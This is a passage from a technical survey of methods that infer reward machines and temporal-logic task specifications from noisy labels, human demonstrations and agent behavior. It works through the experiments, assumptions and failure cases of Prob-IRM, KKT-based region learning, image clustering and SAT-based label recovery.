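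| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | succeeds | much worse than without noise | never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | succeeds | worse still | fails |
| Places A, B, C, D in order | succeeds at 90%, weaker at 80% | fails to converge | fails |
| Red, green, blue | succeeds | much worse than without noise | learns slowly |
| Red before green, blue at any time | succeeds | worse than without noise | succeeds, but slowly |
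| Red, green, blue, cyan | succeeds | fails | fails |

Where Prob-IRM succeeded, it did about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, though it often took longer to reach that level. The last failure of ISA is little evidence of how noise affects it, since it also failed with perfect detectors. Parac and colleagues attribute this to their training setup, which gave ISA so many conflicting examples at once that it ran out of time.

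The method stopped working in harder tests. In the 2024 version, when every relevant detector was noisy, runs at 50% didn't finish within 24 hours, and the researchers put the practical limit at about 75%. In the 2026 version, when detections were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. The chance of recording a successful episode without any label errors shrinks with each added place.

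Parac and colleagues also replaced the simulated noise with trained classifiers. The classifiers' average F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed events and false alarms, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Prob-IRM did only slightly worse than the handwritten machine, but neither solved the task consistently.

### A useful machine can be the wrong description

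Good performance is weaker evidence than it seems that a learned machine captures an agent's goal. When all the relevant detectors in the Coffee task were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct handwritten one. With the correct machine, false coffee and office labels gradually raised the belief that the task had succeeded, which could end an episode early. This false belief grew more slowly with the learned machine, which had adapted to the detectors' errors and so described the task and the detectors together.

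Weighting the examples can also make the learner drop part of a goal. In a simple case described by Parac and colleagues, the agent succeeds by reaching either A or B. The examples have a total weight of 10, and adding a transition to the machine carries a penalty of 6. If half of the successes come through each place, ignoring B carries a penalty of only 5, so the learner keeps a machine that accepts only A. If the agent later reaches B more often, the learner switches to a machine that accepts only B, and it may alternate between the two forever. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice because each switch takes more episodes than the last. An observer who stopped at any point would still report only half of the goal.

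They also describe an error not caused by noise. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, the shortest state machine that fits all the traces leaves out the coffee requirement. It predicts success correctly in this building but would be wrong in one where the agent can reach the office without passing the coffee machine.

The double counting that Li and colleagues found also affects Prob-IRM. If the agent keeps bumping into a wall beside the coffee machine, repeated readings of the same cell raise its belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments, but the same mistake can do a lot of harm in other settings, as it does with the Kitchen agent.

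### Formulas from traces with flipped propositions

Fahim and colleagues also study errors in the truth values of propositions, but they learn LTL formulas without using probabilities. Their method takes traces that a person has marked as good or bad, and assumes that at most $k$ true-or-false entries in each trace are wrong. For each recorded trace, it lists as candidates all traces that differ from it in at most $k$ entries. For example, with two propositions and $k = 1$, the recorded trace {a}, {b} has five candidates, including itself. The method then searches for the shortest formula that fits at least one candidate for each recorded trace, allowing a set share of exceptions.

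This method needs only a limit on the number of errors, not error rates, but it treats likely and absurd corrections alike. The number of candidates also grows quickly. With three propositions, ten time steps and up to four errors, each recorded trace has 31,931 candidates.

The results are modest. None of the ten formulas that the method learned is equivalent to the true one. Some examples are:

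| True formula | Learned formula |
|---|---|
| **G**((hot ∧ occupied) → **X** AC) | **G**(AC → occupied) |
| **G**($x_1$ → **G** $x_0$) | **G**($x_1$ → $x_0$) |
| **G** ¬$x_0$ | ¬$x_0$ |
| **F** $x_0$ | $x_0$ |

The first true formula requires the air conditioning to come on one step after a room is hot and occupied. The learned formula requires the room to be occupied whenever the air conditioning is on, so a controller that never turned on the air conditioning would satisfy the formula. Fahim and colleagues acknowledge that the learned formula reverses the relationship and omits the temperature. They call their results preliminary but argue that they are still closer to the truth than those of an earlier method.

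Some of the advantage over the earlier method also came from a hint about which propositions matter, which the person giving the hint must already know. The earlier method improved considerably when the researchers modified it so that they could require "AC" and "occupied" to appear in the formula. In one of the four air-conditioning tests, it found the same formula as the new method in 0.86 seconds instead of 27.2.

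### When a missing event looks like noise

Prob-IRM, Li et al. and Fahim et al. all try to recover from errors in a prewritten list of propositions. If the list is incomplete, tolerating errors can hide the fact that propositions are missing.

Suppose that coffee must be delivered to the office in a clean cup, but no proposition mentions cups. Some episodes with the trace {coffee}, {office} then succeed and others fail. If the detectors were perfect, this contradiction would prove that the labels omit something relevant, because no machine can give one trace two outcomes. Fahim and colleagues' method could instead delete "coffee" from each failed trace and infer the goal **F**(coffee ∧ **F** office) with no remaining errors. Prob-IRM could keep the same goal, with the weight of the failed episodes counted as a penalty.

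Known error rates would help somewhat. If the coffee detector gives few false alarms but 40% of the apparent deliveries fail, detector errors can't explain the failures. Prob-IRM's average error would also stay high, so it would keep rerunning the learner. But each new search would use the same propositions, none of which distinguish a clean cup from a dirty one.

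## Propositions learned from demonstrations

When a person shows a robot how to do a task, the places they go out of their way to reach or pause at help show which propositions matter. One kind of system uses this information to fit propositions of a given form. For example, if the proposition is "the robot is inside a certain box", the system infers the box's edges. The other kind starts with images and groups similar ones into events, with no form given in advance.

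### A dinner table with the propositions supplied

There is much less to infer when the propositions are fixed in advance. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) infers the rules for setting a dinner table from 71 demonstrations by six people. A motion-capture system tracked the demonstrators' wrists and eight pieces, including plates, a fork and a mug. Each piece has a proposition that is true when the piece is within a set tolerance of its correct position. Another proposition is true while both wrists stay clear of a centerpiece.

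Every candidate formula combines three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and subtasks that must happen before others. The method only has to choose the clauses, and it gives each formula a probability. A formula with one extra clause gets twice the likelihood from each demonstration that satisfies the formula, so the method favors strict formulas that the demonstrations rarely break.

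The true rules were to avoid the centerpiece, set out every piece the meal required, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. The true formula was always among the five most probable under one choice of prior. Under another, the most probable formula also required placing the fork before the spoon, because people had done this in all but four of the demonstrations.

The method inferred an ordering rule incorrectly, but the researchers had specified where the fork belongs, so it could not get that position wrong.

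### Regions with unknown edges

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, designed a method that can learn such positions. Each proposition has the form

$$p_i \text{ is true in state } x \iff g_i(\eta_i(x), \theta_i) \le 0$$

The function $\eta_i$ computes the quantities that the proposition depends on. For a robot arm, it could convert joint angles into the gripper's position. The function $g_i$ sets the region's shape, such as a box, and the numbers $\theta_i$ set the positions of its edges. The designer supplies $\eta_i$, $g_i$ and the number of propositions. The learner must find $\theta_i$ and can also search for the LTL formula that combines the propositions.

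The method needs only successful demonstrations, which is useful in robotics because people don't want to demonstrate failures such as spilling a drink. But it assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while trying to keep some quantity low, such as the length of the path. A long detour therefore suggests that a shorter path would have violated the formula.

### How one detour fixes an edge

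Suppose a person walks from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and must visit a rectangular service area on the way. The learner knows the formula, "eventually in the area", but not the area's edges. The person walks straight to (2, 1.5), turns, and walks straight to the goal. This path is 5 units long, while the direct path is 4.

Let $\theta$ be the height of the area's lower edge, and assume for now that the area is wide and tall enough for its other edges not to matter. Three candidate values give:

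| Lower edge $\theta$ | Shortest path that visits the area | Does the walk fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | turns at (2, 1), length 4.47 | No, it is longer than necessary |
| 1.5 | turns at (2, 1.5), length 5 | Yes |
| 2 | turns at (2, 2), length 5.66 | No, it never reaches the area |

If the learner knew only that the walk succeeded, it could conclude that $\theta$ is at most 1.5. Because it also assumes that the walker wanted a short path, it can conclude that $\theta$ is exactly 1.5.

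Chou and colleagues don't try out values one by one. They use the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, a set of equations and inequalities that the solution of a constrained optimization problem normally has to satisfy. In the example, the walker chooses a turning point $(x, y)$ to minimize the path length $c(x, y)$, subject to $\theta - y \le 0$. The conditions introduce a number $\lambda$, called a multiplier, which measures how strongly the constraint pushes against the solution:

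- *Feasibility:* the turning point is in the area, so $\theta - y \le 0$.
- *Nonnegativity:* $\lambda \ge 0$.
- *Complementary slackness:* $\lambda(\theta - y) = 0$, so a constraint can push only if the turning point is exactly on the edge.
- *Stationarity:* $\nabla c + \lambda \nabla(\theta - y) = 0$, so the push exactly balances the walker's wish for a shorter path.

At (2, 1.5), raising the turning point lengthens each half of the path at a rate of $1.5/2.5 = 0.6$, or 1.2 for the two halves together. The vertical part of the stationarity condition is therefore $1.2 - \lambda = 0$, which gives $\lambda = 1.2$. Since $\lambda$ is not zero, complementary slackness requires $\theta = y = 1.5$.

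The horizontal part is already zero, so this walk doesn't determine the left or right edge, and the top edge could be anywhere from 1.5 upward. The turning point is the only point that must be inside the area, but everything below 1.5 must be outside. Other walks can determine the other edges. If someone starts at (0, 2), walks right to (1, 2) and comes straight back, the left edge must be at 1.

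Chou and colleagues extend these conditions to several propositions and to every time step. They write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with both continuous quantities and yes-or-no choices. For demonstrations that are only roughly optimal, the program minimizes violations of stationarity and complementary slackness instead of ruling them out.

A small test compared the new method with TeLEx, an earlier program that looks for a formula the demonstrations only just satisfy. The demonstrator had to visit a rectangle with one known edge and three unknown ones. The new method recovered the rectangle exactly, while TeLEx returned different rectangles on different runs because many rectangles can just touch the same path.

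### Cheaper paths as counterexamples

The learner has a harder problem when it doesn't know the formula either. A formula that is always true fits any successful demonstration. Even the walk to (2, 1.5) has a second explanation, in which the walker is avoiding a region rather than visiting one. The walk is the shortest way over a thin wall at $x = 2$ that reaches up to 1.5 and extends far enough down. A walk that starts and ends to the left of the wall would distinguish the two explanations, because only a walker with a region to visit would still make a detour.

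To find the formula, the method alternates between proposing a candidate and trying to refute it:

1. It finds a formula of the current size, together with region edges, that fits all the demonstrations and the KKT conditions.
2. For each demonstration, it looks for a substantially cheaper path that satisfies the candidate formula and the known constraints, such as the start and the goal.
3. If it finds one, the candidate must be wrong, because a demonstrator with that goal would have taken a cheaper path. The method stores the path as an example that the true formula must reject, then returns to the first step.
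4. If it finds none, it returns the candidate. If it runs out of formulas of the current size, it allows a slightly larger one.

"Substantially cheaper" means costing less than $c/(1+\delta)$, where $c$ is the cost of the demonstration and $\delta$ is an allowance for imperfect demonstrators. In the walking example, the demonstration has length 5 and the direct path has length 4, so the direct path refutes the always-true formula only if $4 < 5/(1+\delta)$, that is, if $\delta < 0.25$. If $\delta$ is 0.25 or more, the direct path does not refute the formula, because the demonstrator may have taken the detour through carelessness.

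Chou and colleagues also use a quicker test called *spec-optimality*. If the demonstrator could have saved effort by leaving out a visit, the formula must require that visit. This test rejects "visit A or B" when the demonstrator made an extra effort to visit both. It can't always identify the required order, because if A is closer, a person told to visit A before B may take the same path as a person free to choose.

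### What the guarantees cover

If the cost function is known, the method returns the shortest formula under which every demonstration is optimal, up to the allowance $\delta$. The proof makes three assumptions:

- the planner always finds a cheaper path if there is one;
- each demonstration is locally optimal, which means that no small change to the path would improve it while keeping the same pattern of true and false propositions;
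- the true formula, regions and cost are among those that the learner can consider.

If the formula and the cost function are both known, the method is also guaranteed to be correct about every point it marks as certainly inside or certainly outside the true region. If the cost function is unknown, the general method may have to try infinitely many candidates and never finish.

The first assumption can fail because the planner that Chou and colleagues use for complicated robots is fast but can miss a better path. The third assumption is similar to the one discussed in "What a fixed set of propositions cannot express". If the walker turned at (2, 1.5) to stay in the shade, and $\eta$ contains only positions, the learner may describe a rectangle that happened to be shady that day.

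The assumption that demonstrations are optimal may also fail when the demonstrator is a trained network. If the agent habitually takes an unnecessary detour, the learner would wrongly infer that it has to visit or avoid some region.

### Coffee, a robot arm and a quadrotor

In the first larger experiment, a point robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. The learner knew the regions and had to find the formula. A demonstration on one map was not enough to show that the robot had to visit the coffee machine before the goal, because the most efficient route passed through them in that order anyway. On a second map, the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before the goal. With one demonstration from each map, the method found the true formula after two rounds of proposals.

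In the next test, a robot arm with seven joints had to press a button on a faucet, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup at a safe angle after grasping it. The method used two human demonstrations recorded in virtual reality, with $\delta$ set to 0.7. Two of the six propositions were distractors, one for a different cup and one for an area where the robot could hand the cup over. The method recovered the true formula in three rounds of about 30 minutes each and left out both distractors.

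Although both demonstrations passed through the handover area, the method left it out because passing through it took no extra effort. That was correct here, but if the customer had wanted the cup to go that way, the demonstrations would have looked the same and the method would have missed part of the goal.

The arm experiment provides little evidence about learning regions, because the learner started with an estimate of each region and could adjust it only slightly. Most estimates stayed the same, and two boxes shrank a little because smaller boxes fitted the optimality conditions better.

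A better test used a simulated quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, that had to visit three regions around a building without hitting the building. The learner did not know the formula, the weights in the cost function or the edges of the four boxes that represented the regions and the building. With one demonstration, it labeled the building as a region to visit and one of the regions as the obstacle, because the data did not determine which symbol stood for which box. With two or more, it found the right formula, and with four, it recovered the formula, weights and edges exactly in 44 minutes.

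This is a strong result for four demonstrations. But the aircraft's state consists of twelve numbers, including speeds and angles, and the designers chose to define the propositions as boxes over only the three position coordinates. The learner therefore could not have discovered a rule to pass the building slowly.

### Thresholds on chosen signals

*Signal temporal logic* (STL) applies the same idea to measurements that change over time, such as speed or force. Its atomic predicates have the form $f(x(t)) \ge 0$, so "the speed is at least 2" uses $f = \text{speed} - 2$. Each formula also has a *robustness* value, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it doesn't. The magnitude of this value measures how strongly the signal satisfies or violates the formula.

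In *parametric* STL, the constants are unknown. *Video2STL* (2026) describes the task of fitting them to expert trajectories. Given a template such as "eventually the height is at least $\theta$", the task is to find the values of $\theta$ for which the trajectories satisfy it. In the walking example, the greatest height reached is 1.5, so the robustness of this formula is $1.5 - \theta$ and every $\theta$ up to 1.5 fits.

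When a predicate compares height with a threshold, someone has to choose height as the signal. The predicates in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) are more flexible because each compares a weighted sum of signals with a threshold. If a learner can choose the weights, it can find that a combination of speed and distance matters, but it can only combine signals that were recorded.

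Searching for thresholds and formulas together is also slow. Shah and colleagues ran TempLogIn, an earlier program that does both, on their simulated navigation tasks. With three clauses, it took 33 minutes and captured none of the required temporal behavior. With five clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025), a more recent method, does better. It combines an evolutionary search over formulas with reinforcement learning. The search looks for a formula that all the expert trajectories satisfy and the trajectories of earlier learned policies violate. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximize reward while obeying that formula. A policy that obeys the formula but does something the expert never did helps to expose a missing rule, much as the lower-cost paths do in Chou and colleagues' method.

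The learned thresholds were often very close to the true ones:

| Task | Threshold | True | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid colored regions | distance to keep from red | 0.2 | 0.205 |
| | distance to keep from blue until green | 0.25 | 0.267 |
| Visit colored regions in order | distance that counts as reaching red | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| Wipe a surface | force to maintain | 1.6 | 1.661 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | tilt at which a contact rule starts | 34.88° | 34.68° |
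| | tilt at which the gripper may let go | 4.217° | 0.241° |

Cho and colleagues tested trajectories that obeyed these learned formulas in new environments. The share that broke the true rule was 1.3% in the first task, 18.5% in the second, zero in the third and 11.2% in the fourth. The second task had the worst result despite its accurate thresholds, so accurate thresholds don't guarantee a correct formula.

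The researchers gave features related to the true rule to every method they compared. In the navigation tasks, for example, the state already contained the distances to the nearest red, green and blue regions. An observer of the maze agents in "Maze agents that follow a color channel" could have fitted a threshold to the distance from a yellow object without considering brightness in the green channel.

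### Events from clusters of images

In *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) learn a reward machine and a labeling function together from video of a robot arm moving blocks, without using chosen signals. Their method has four steps.

1. *Turn images into features.* The researchers crop each frame to the part of the table that matters. ResNet-50, a neural network trained to classify ordinary photographs, then converts the frame $s$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$.
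2. *Find dense groups.* The method assumes that a demonstration contains more frames that look like a completed subgoal than frames that look like any particular moment in between. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN looks for places where many feature lists lie close together and treats isolated frames as noise. Nobody has to tell it how many groups there are.
3. *Make propositions.* From each cluster, the method picks the frame closest to the average as a *prototype*, $s_i^*$. The corresponding proposition $p_i$ is true in frame $s$ when

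$$\lVert \phi(s) - \phi(s_i^*) \rVert < \kappa$$

4. *Connect the events.* Each prototype also becomes a state of the reward machine. The method follows the demonstrations and adds a transition whenever one prototype comes after another.

Suppose a robot has to put a red block and a green block in their places. One demonstration begins with the red block and the other with the green one. The clusters correspond to "neither in place", "only red", "only green" and "both". The machine then has two routes from the first state to the last.

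The machine gives the agent a reward of 1 for reaching the final state, 0 for a step toward it, a small penalty for staying put, and a larger penalty for moving away. The agent learns a separate estimate of the value of its actions for each machine state. Each action picks up whatever is at one pixel of a top-down image and puts it down at another. The agent also sees a top-down picture of each prototype that could come next, which helps it choose where to put a block.

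### Five tasks with blocks

Baert and colleagues tested the method in simulation. A scripted expert produced the demonstrations, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Matching distance $\kappa$ | DBSCAN minimum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 1 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Place two blocks | 2 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Build a three-block pyramid | 2 | 2.3 | 30 |
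| Stack three blocks | 1 | 3.0 | 40 |
| Place three blocks | 6 | 1.9 | 110 |

The method inferred the correct machine for all five tasks. For each task, the researchers then trained ten agents with the inferred machine and ten with a correct handwritten one, whose propositions used the blocks' exact positions. The two groups learned at similar rates in most tasks and placed the blocks with about the same accuracy. Agents with the handwritten machine reached a higher reward when stacking three blocks. In the task of placing three blocks, agents with the inferred machine had a lower average error, but only because two runs with the handwritten machine failed to learn.

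The inferred propositions also caused a failure specific to them. Sometimes an agent put a block in the right place, but the image was not close enough to the prototype, so the machine stayed in its old state and the agent could be stuck until the end of the episode.

### When two frames count as the same event

The method of Baert and colleagues is given no definition of a block, but people still choose what counts as the same event when they choose the feature extractor. The extractor, ResNet-50, was trained to classify photographs, so a difference that is important for the task may hardly change its output. The crop and the camera angle also determine what the features can contain.

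The clustering settings determine how finely DBSCAN divides the frames. Settings that are too loose may merge "only red" with "both", while settings that are too strict may split one arrangement of blocks into several events because the arm was in different positions.

The distance $\kappa$ then decides which new frames match a prototype. A machine can be in only one state at a time, so the researchers tuned $\kappa$ to let at most one proposition be true in any frame. If the two closest prototypes are a distance $d$ apart, any $\kappa$ up to $d/2$ ensures this, because no frame can be less than $d/2$ from both. But a small $\kappa$ makes it more likely that a correctly placed block will not match its prototype. DBSCAN can also link two distant frames through a chain of similar ones, so a frame may belong to a cluster but be too far from the cluster's prototype to match it.

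The researchers already knew the five tasks, so they could check whether a machine was correct. An observer trying to discover an unknown goal could not check this, and different settings could produce different machines.

The assumption that subgoals fill many frames works well for blocks, which stay where the robot puts them, but it would work badly for the throws in the bedroom games of Davidson and colleagues. A ball is in the air only briefly and looks different in each frame, so clustering could easily miss the proposition "in motion". It could also treat a pause that serves no purpose as an event.

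Each proposition also describes a whole scene, so the method has no separate proposition for "the red block is in place" that would apply wherever the other blocks are. With ten blocks to place in any order, there would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ scenes. Each demonstration goes from five placed blocks to six only once, and there are 1,260 ways to take that step, so showing them all would require at least 1,260 demonstrations. A designer could describe the same task with ten propositions, one for each block. Baert and colleagues suggest using features that represent objects separately.

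### Relative poses instead of whole scenes

*SymSkill* (Shao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) learns predicates about pairs of objects. It splits a demonstration wherever an object starts or stops moving. It then records the *pose* (position and orientation) of the gripper relative to the object it handles, and of that object relative to a reference object, such as a cup relative to a sink. It fits a normal distribution to these poses, and the predicate is true when a new pose is close enough to the average.

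Such a predicate applies to any pair of objects of the right types, regardless of the rest of the scene. However, the method needs more information than a video, because it assumes that the exact pose and type of every relevant object are known. A vision-language model chooses the reference object from a list. This is a smaller role than in some methods tested in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025), where such a model proposes the predicates.

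After learning from five to ten demonstrations per task, a simulated robot succeeded in 85% of trials across 12 kitchen tasks. The rate was 100% for seven of them, including opening a drawer, and 20% for moving an object from the counter to the stove. The researchers simplified the tasks by keeping only one variant of each fixture, such as cabinets that open to the left.

The learned predicates could also express new goals. In one example, the goal was for the cheese to be on the counter and the cabinet door to be closed. The robot worked out that it had to open the door first, then chained six learned skills without further demonstrations. These predicates are much closer to a reusable goal vocabulary than whole-scene prototypes are.

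A method that learns from few demonstrations can easily mistake a coincidence for a rule. When Shao and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that also clusters relative poses, it often selected predicates that fitted the demonstrations but were useless for planning. Their own method learned from five minutes of play with a real robot gripper that something must be on the white plate before the robot picks anything up from the red plate, because this happened to be true in every demonstration.

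More varied demonstrations could correct that mistake, since someone would eventually use the red plate while the white one was empty. But they could not add a predicate for whether a plate is clean, because these predicates measure only pose.

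## Labels recovered from an agent's behavior alone

The method in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* starts from a numbered list of states and the probability of each action after each history of states. A solver uses these to work out both a reward machine and a label for every state. Unlike learning propositions from demonstrations, the method doesn't depend on a designer's choice of measurements or image features.

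### What behavior reveals when the labels are known

The method extends an earlier one by the same researchers, presented in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025). In that paper, the observer knows the labeling function but sees neither the rewards nor the state of the agent's reward machine. The agent's policy depends on both the environment state and the machine state. Each environment state has exactly one label, whereas a label in OfficeWorld is a set of propositions.

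In the running example, an agent patrols a 4 by 4 grid divided into rooms A, B, C and D. It must visit the rooms in that order repeatedly and earns a reward of 1 for each completed round. The reward machine has four states, one for each room the agent may need to visit next.

An observer can identify such a machine only up to *policy equivalence*. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their best policies give the same action probabilities in every state after every possible history, so watching the agent in that environment cannot tell them apart. In the patrol task, six machines fitted the behavior, and they differed only in how they numbered their three non-initial states.

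Behavior alone may not distinguish success from failure, as a task with three colored blocks shows. A robot has to build one arrangement and then another, after which it earns 1 at every step forever. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement on the way, it earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random. The true machine has separate states for success and failure, but the method found a smaller machine that combines them into a single final state and fits the behavior equally well. With four states allowed, as in the true machine, more than 1,000 solutions fitted the same data.

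### The same cell after two histories

Both methods rely on one inference. If an agent acts differently in the same environment state after two histories, those histories must have led its reward machine to different states. This follows from how the agent chooses its actions:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s, \tau) = \pi(a \mid s, u_\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the history of environment states leading to $s$, and $u_\tau$ is the machine state after reading the labels along $\tau$. The left-hand side is the *history policy*, which the observer can see, and the right-hand side is the policy the agent uses. If two histories lead to the same machine state, the right-hand side is the same for both, so the agent behaves the same way after either one.

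We cannot infer that two histories lead to the same machine state just because the agent acts the same way after both. Different states can call for the same actions, as success and failure do in the block task.

Suppose an agent walks back and forth along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3. From the middle cell, it usually heads for the end it has visited less recently. Sometimes it returns to the end it just left, so every walk along the corridor is possible.

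| Cells visited so far | Usual next move |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | right |
| 1, 2, 1, 2 | right |
| 1, 2, 3, 2 | left |
| 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2 | right |

The agent is in cell 2 at the end of every row, so the third history must lead to a different machine state from each of the others. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of histories a *negative example*. Negative examples can be found without knowing what the agent wants or what any cell contains.

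### From pairs to a labeling

When the labels are unknown, each pair restricts the labels and the machine jointly. The researchers give these restrictions to a *satisfiability (SAT) solver*, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints, or proves that there are none. The problem has two kinds of variables:

- $\mathbf{L}_{pk}$ is 1 if environment state $k$ has label $p$, and 0 otherwise;
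- $b_{jpi}$ is 1 if label $p$ moves the machine from state $i$ to state $j$, and 0 otherwise.

The patrol grid has 16 cells and four labels, so the labeling requires 64 variables. The machine requires another 64, because each of its four states needs a destination for each of the four labels, and there are four possible destinations.

To be well formed, a solution must give every cell exactly one label and every combination of machine state and label exactly one destination. The solver also assigns label 1 to the first cell, which removes some solutions that differ only in how the labels are named. This still leaves $4^{15}$ labelings and $4^{16}$ sets of transitions, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ combinations.

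The negative examples do the rest of the work. To find where a history leads, the solver looks up each cell's label and follows the corresponding transition. In matrix form, for a history of cells $k_1, \dots, k_t$, this is

$$v_\tau = M_{k_t} \cdots M_{k_2} M_{k_1} e_1$$

The vector $e_1$ marks the machine's starting state, and $v_\tau$ marks its state after $\tau$. Each matrix $M_k$ contains the transitions for cell $k$'s label, so it depends on both kinds of variables. For each negative example $\{\tau, \tau'\}$, the solver must make $v_\tau \ne v_{\tau'}$.

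An optional *non-stuttering* constraint requires that if a label moves the machine into a state, repeating that label keeps it there. This suits tasks in which it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room. When the labels were known, the constraint reduced the negative examples in the patrol task from 168,341 to 7,264, because histories that differ only in repeated labels become interchangeable.

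With this constraint, the corridor needs three labels. If all three cells share one label, the machine can never change state after the first step. Giving just two of the cells the same label also fails, whatever the size of the machine:

| Cells with the same label | Histories that the machine cannot separate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, 2 | Their traces are identical. |
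| 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, 2 | After cell 1, the same label just repeats. |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2 | After cell 3, the same label just repeats. |

With three labels, a two-state machine is enough. Cell 1 sets it to "heading right", cell 3 sets it to "heading left", and cell 2 leaves it unchanged. The behavior alone shows that the agent treats the two ends differently from each other and from the middle.

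### How long the histories must be

A machine that fits all short histories might fail on a longer one. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* proves that checking histories up to a certain length is enough:

$$l^* = |\mathcal{S}|\, u_{\max}^2$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of environment states, and $u_{\max}$ is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For a 4 by 4 grid and four machine states, the length is $16 \times 4^2 = 256$. Shehab and colleagues had derived the same formula for the case where the labels are known.

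The proof runs the true machine and the learned machine side by side. At each step, the agent is in one of 16 cells and each machine is in one of four states, so there are at most 256 combinations. A history longer than 256 steps must repeat a combination. Cutting out the part between the two occurrences leaves a shorter history that ends in the same cell, with both machines in the same states.

Suppose the learned machine ends in the same state after two long histories, although the agent acts differently after them. Shortening each history in this way changes neither the agent's behavior at the end nor the learned machine's final state. The shortened pair would therefore already have ruled out the learned machine.

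Nobody can check all histories of this length, since a 4 by 4 grid has more than $10^{120}$ walks of 256 cells. In practice, much shorter histories can be enough. The true machine and labeling always satisfy the constraints, so if all remaining solutions are renamings of one another, they are also renamings of the true machine and labeling. In the patrol task, this happened at length 6 with known labels and at length 9 with unknown ones.

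The layout of the environment affects how long the histories must be. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, the shortest sequence of labels leading to the last machine state grew from A, B, C to A, hallway, B, hallway, C. With known labels, histories of length 9 were enough in that version.

The argument for stopping early also assumes that the true machine is within the size bound. For example, an agent might patrol for three rounds and then head for a battery charger. Three rounds take at least 12 moves, so this agent could behave exactly like an ordinary patroller in every history of nine cells. A solver limited to four machine states would then return the ordinary patrol machine, with no sign that anything was missing.

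### A warehouse and a patrol

The method with unknown labels was tested on two tasks in a 4 by 4 grid, where the robot sometimes slips into a neighboring cell. In the first task, a warehouse robot must go to a pickup cell in one corner, then to a drop-off cell in the opposite corner, and repeat this while avoiding four dangerous cells. With histories up to length 9, the solver found 12 solutions. Each solution gave one label to the pickup cell, a second to the drop-off cell, a third to the dangerous cells and a fourth to all the remaining cells. The solutions differed only in naming, because with one label fixed, the other three can be named in six ways and the machine states in two.

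In the second task, the patrol, the solver again used histories up to length 9 and recovered the correct rooms and machine. It found 36 solutions, one for each combination of the six ways to name the three free labels and the six ways to name the three free machine states. The result was the same when the rooms were irregular shapes like Tetris pieces, so the method does not depend on rooms being square.

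At length 9, the patrol produced over 414 million negative examples. The researchers grouped these by the cell in which the histories ended and gave the solver a random sample of 5,000 from each group, or at most 80,000 in total. Sampling doesn't weaken the result, because leaving out constraints can only allow extra solutions, and the solver found none.

To get a count of 36, the solver must have used exactly four labels, the true number. With a fifth, it could have given one cell in room A its own label with the same transitions as the rest of the room, and this would have fitted the behavior equally well, raising the count. An observer who didn't know the number could start with one label and add more until a solution appeared, or allow many labels and then merge those with identical transitions.

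### Pairs that divide the candidates

Most of the 414 million pairs are redundant. To avoid collecting them all, the researchers first solve the problem with short histories, which leaves many candidate solutions. They then look for pairs of longer histories on which these candidates disagree. The score of a pair is

$$\min\{\text{candidates that put both histories in one machine state},\ \text{candidates that separate them}\}$$

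With 100 candidates, a pair of histories can score at most 50. If the agent acts differently after the two histories in a pair that scores 50, the 50 candidates that put them in the same machine state are wrong. If it acts the same, the pair eliminates no candidates, because the agent can take the same actions in different machine states. A pair with the top score therefore has an even chance of eliminating candidates only if the candidates represent the truth reasonably well.

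For the patrol, the researchers began with histories of length 6, which left 1,152 solutions. If each hypothesis appeared under 36 sets of names, the algorithm had only 32 distinct hypotheses to separate. It could check up to 250 pairs at each further length. By length 13, it had reached the correct set of solutions in 96.6% of 30 trials when it scored pairs with 200 sampled candidates, and in 83.3% when it used 100. Choosing pairs at random still left an average of 378 solutions.

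The savings in memory were much larger than those in time:

| Patrol task | All histories | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest length | 9 | 13 |
| Histories stored | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

The initial problem with length 6 took about 2,350 of the 3,545 seconds, so starting with one that is faster to solve might save more time. The warehouse task started from length 3, where more than 150,000 solutions remained and the researchers kept 10,000. With 100 sampled candidates, all 15 trials reached the correct set by length 12. Random selection had made little progress even at length 20.

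To use this algorithm, an observer must be able to choose a history and find out how the agent would act after it. An observer with a copy of a trained network could do this by feeding in the history and reading off the action probabilities, but one with only a fixed set of recordings could not.

### Groups of cells without meanings

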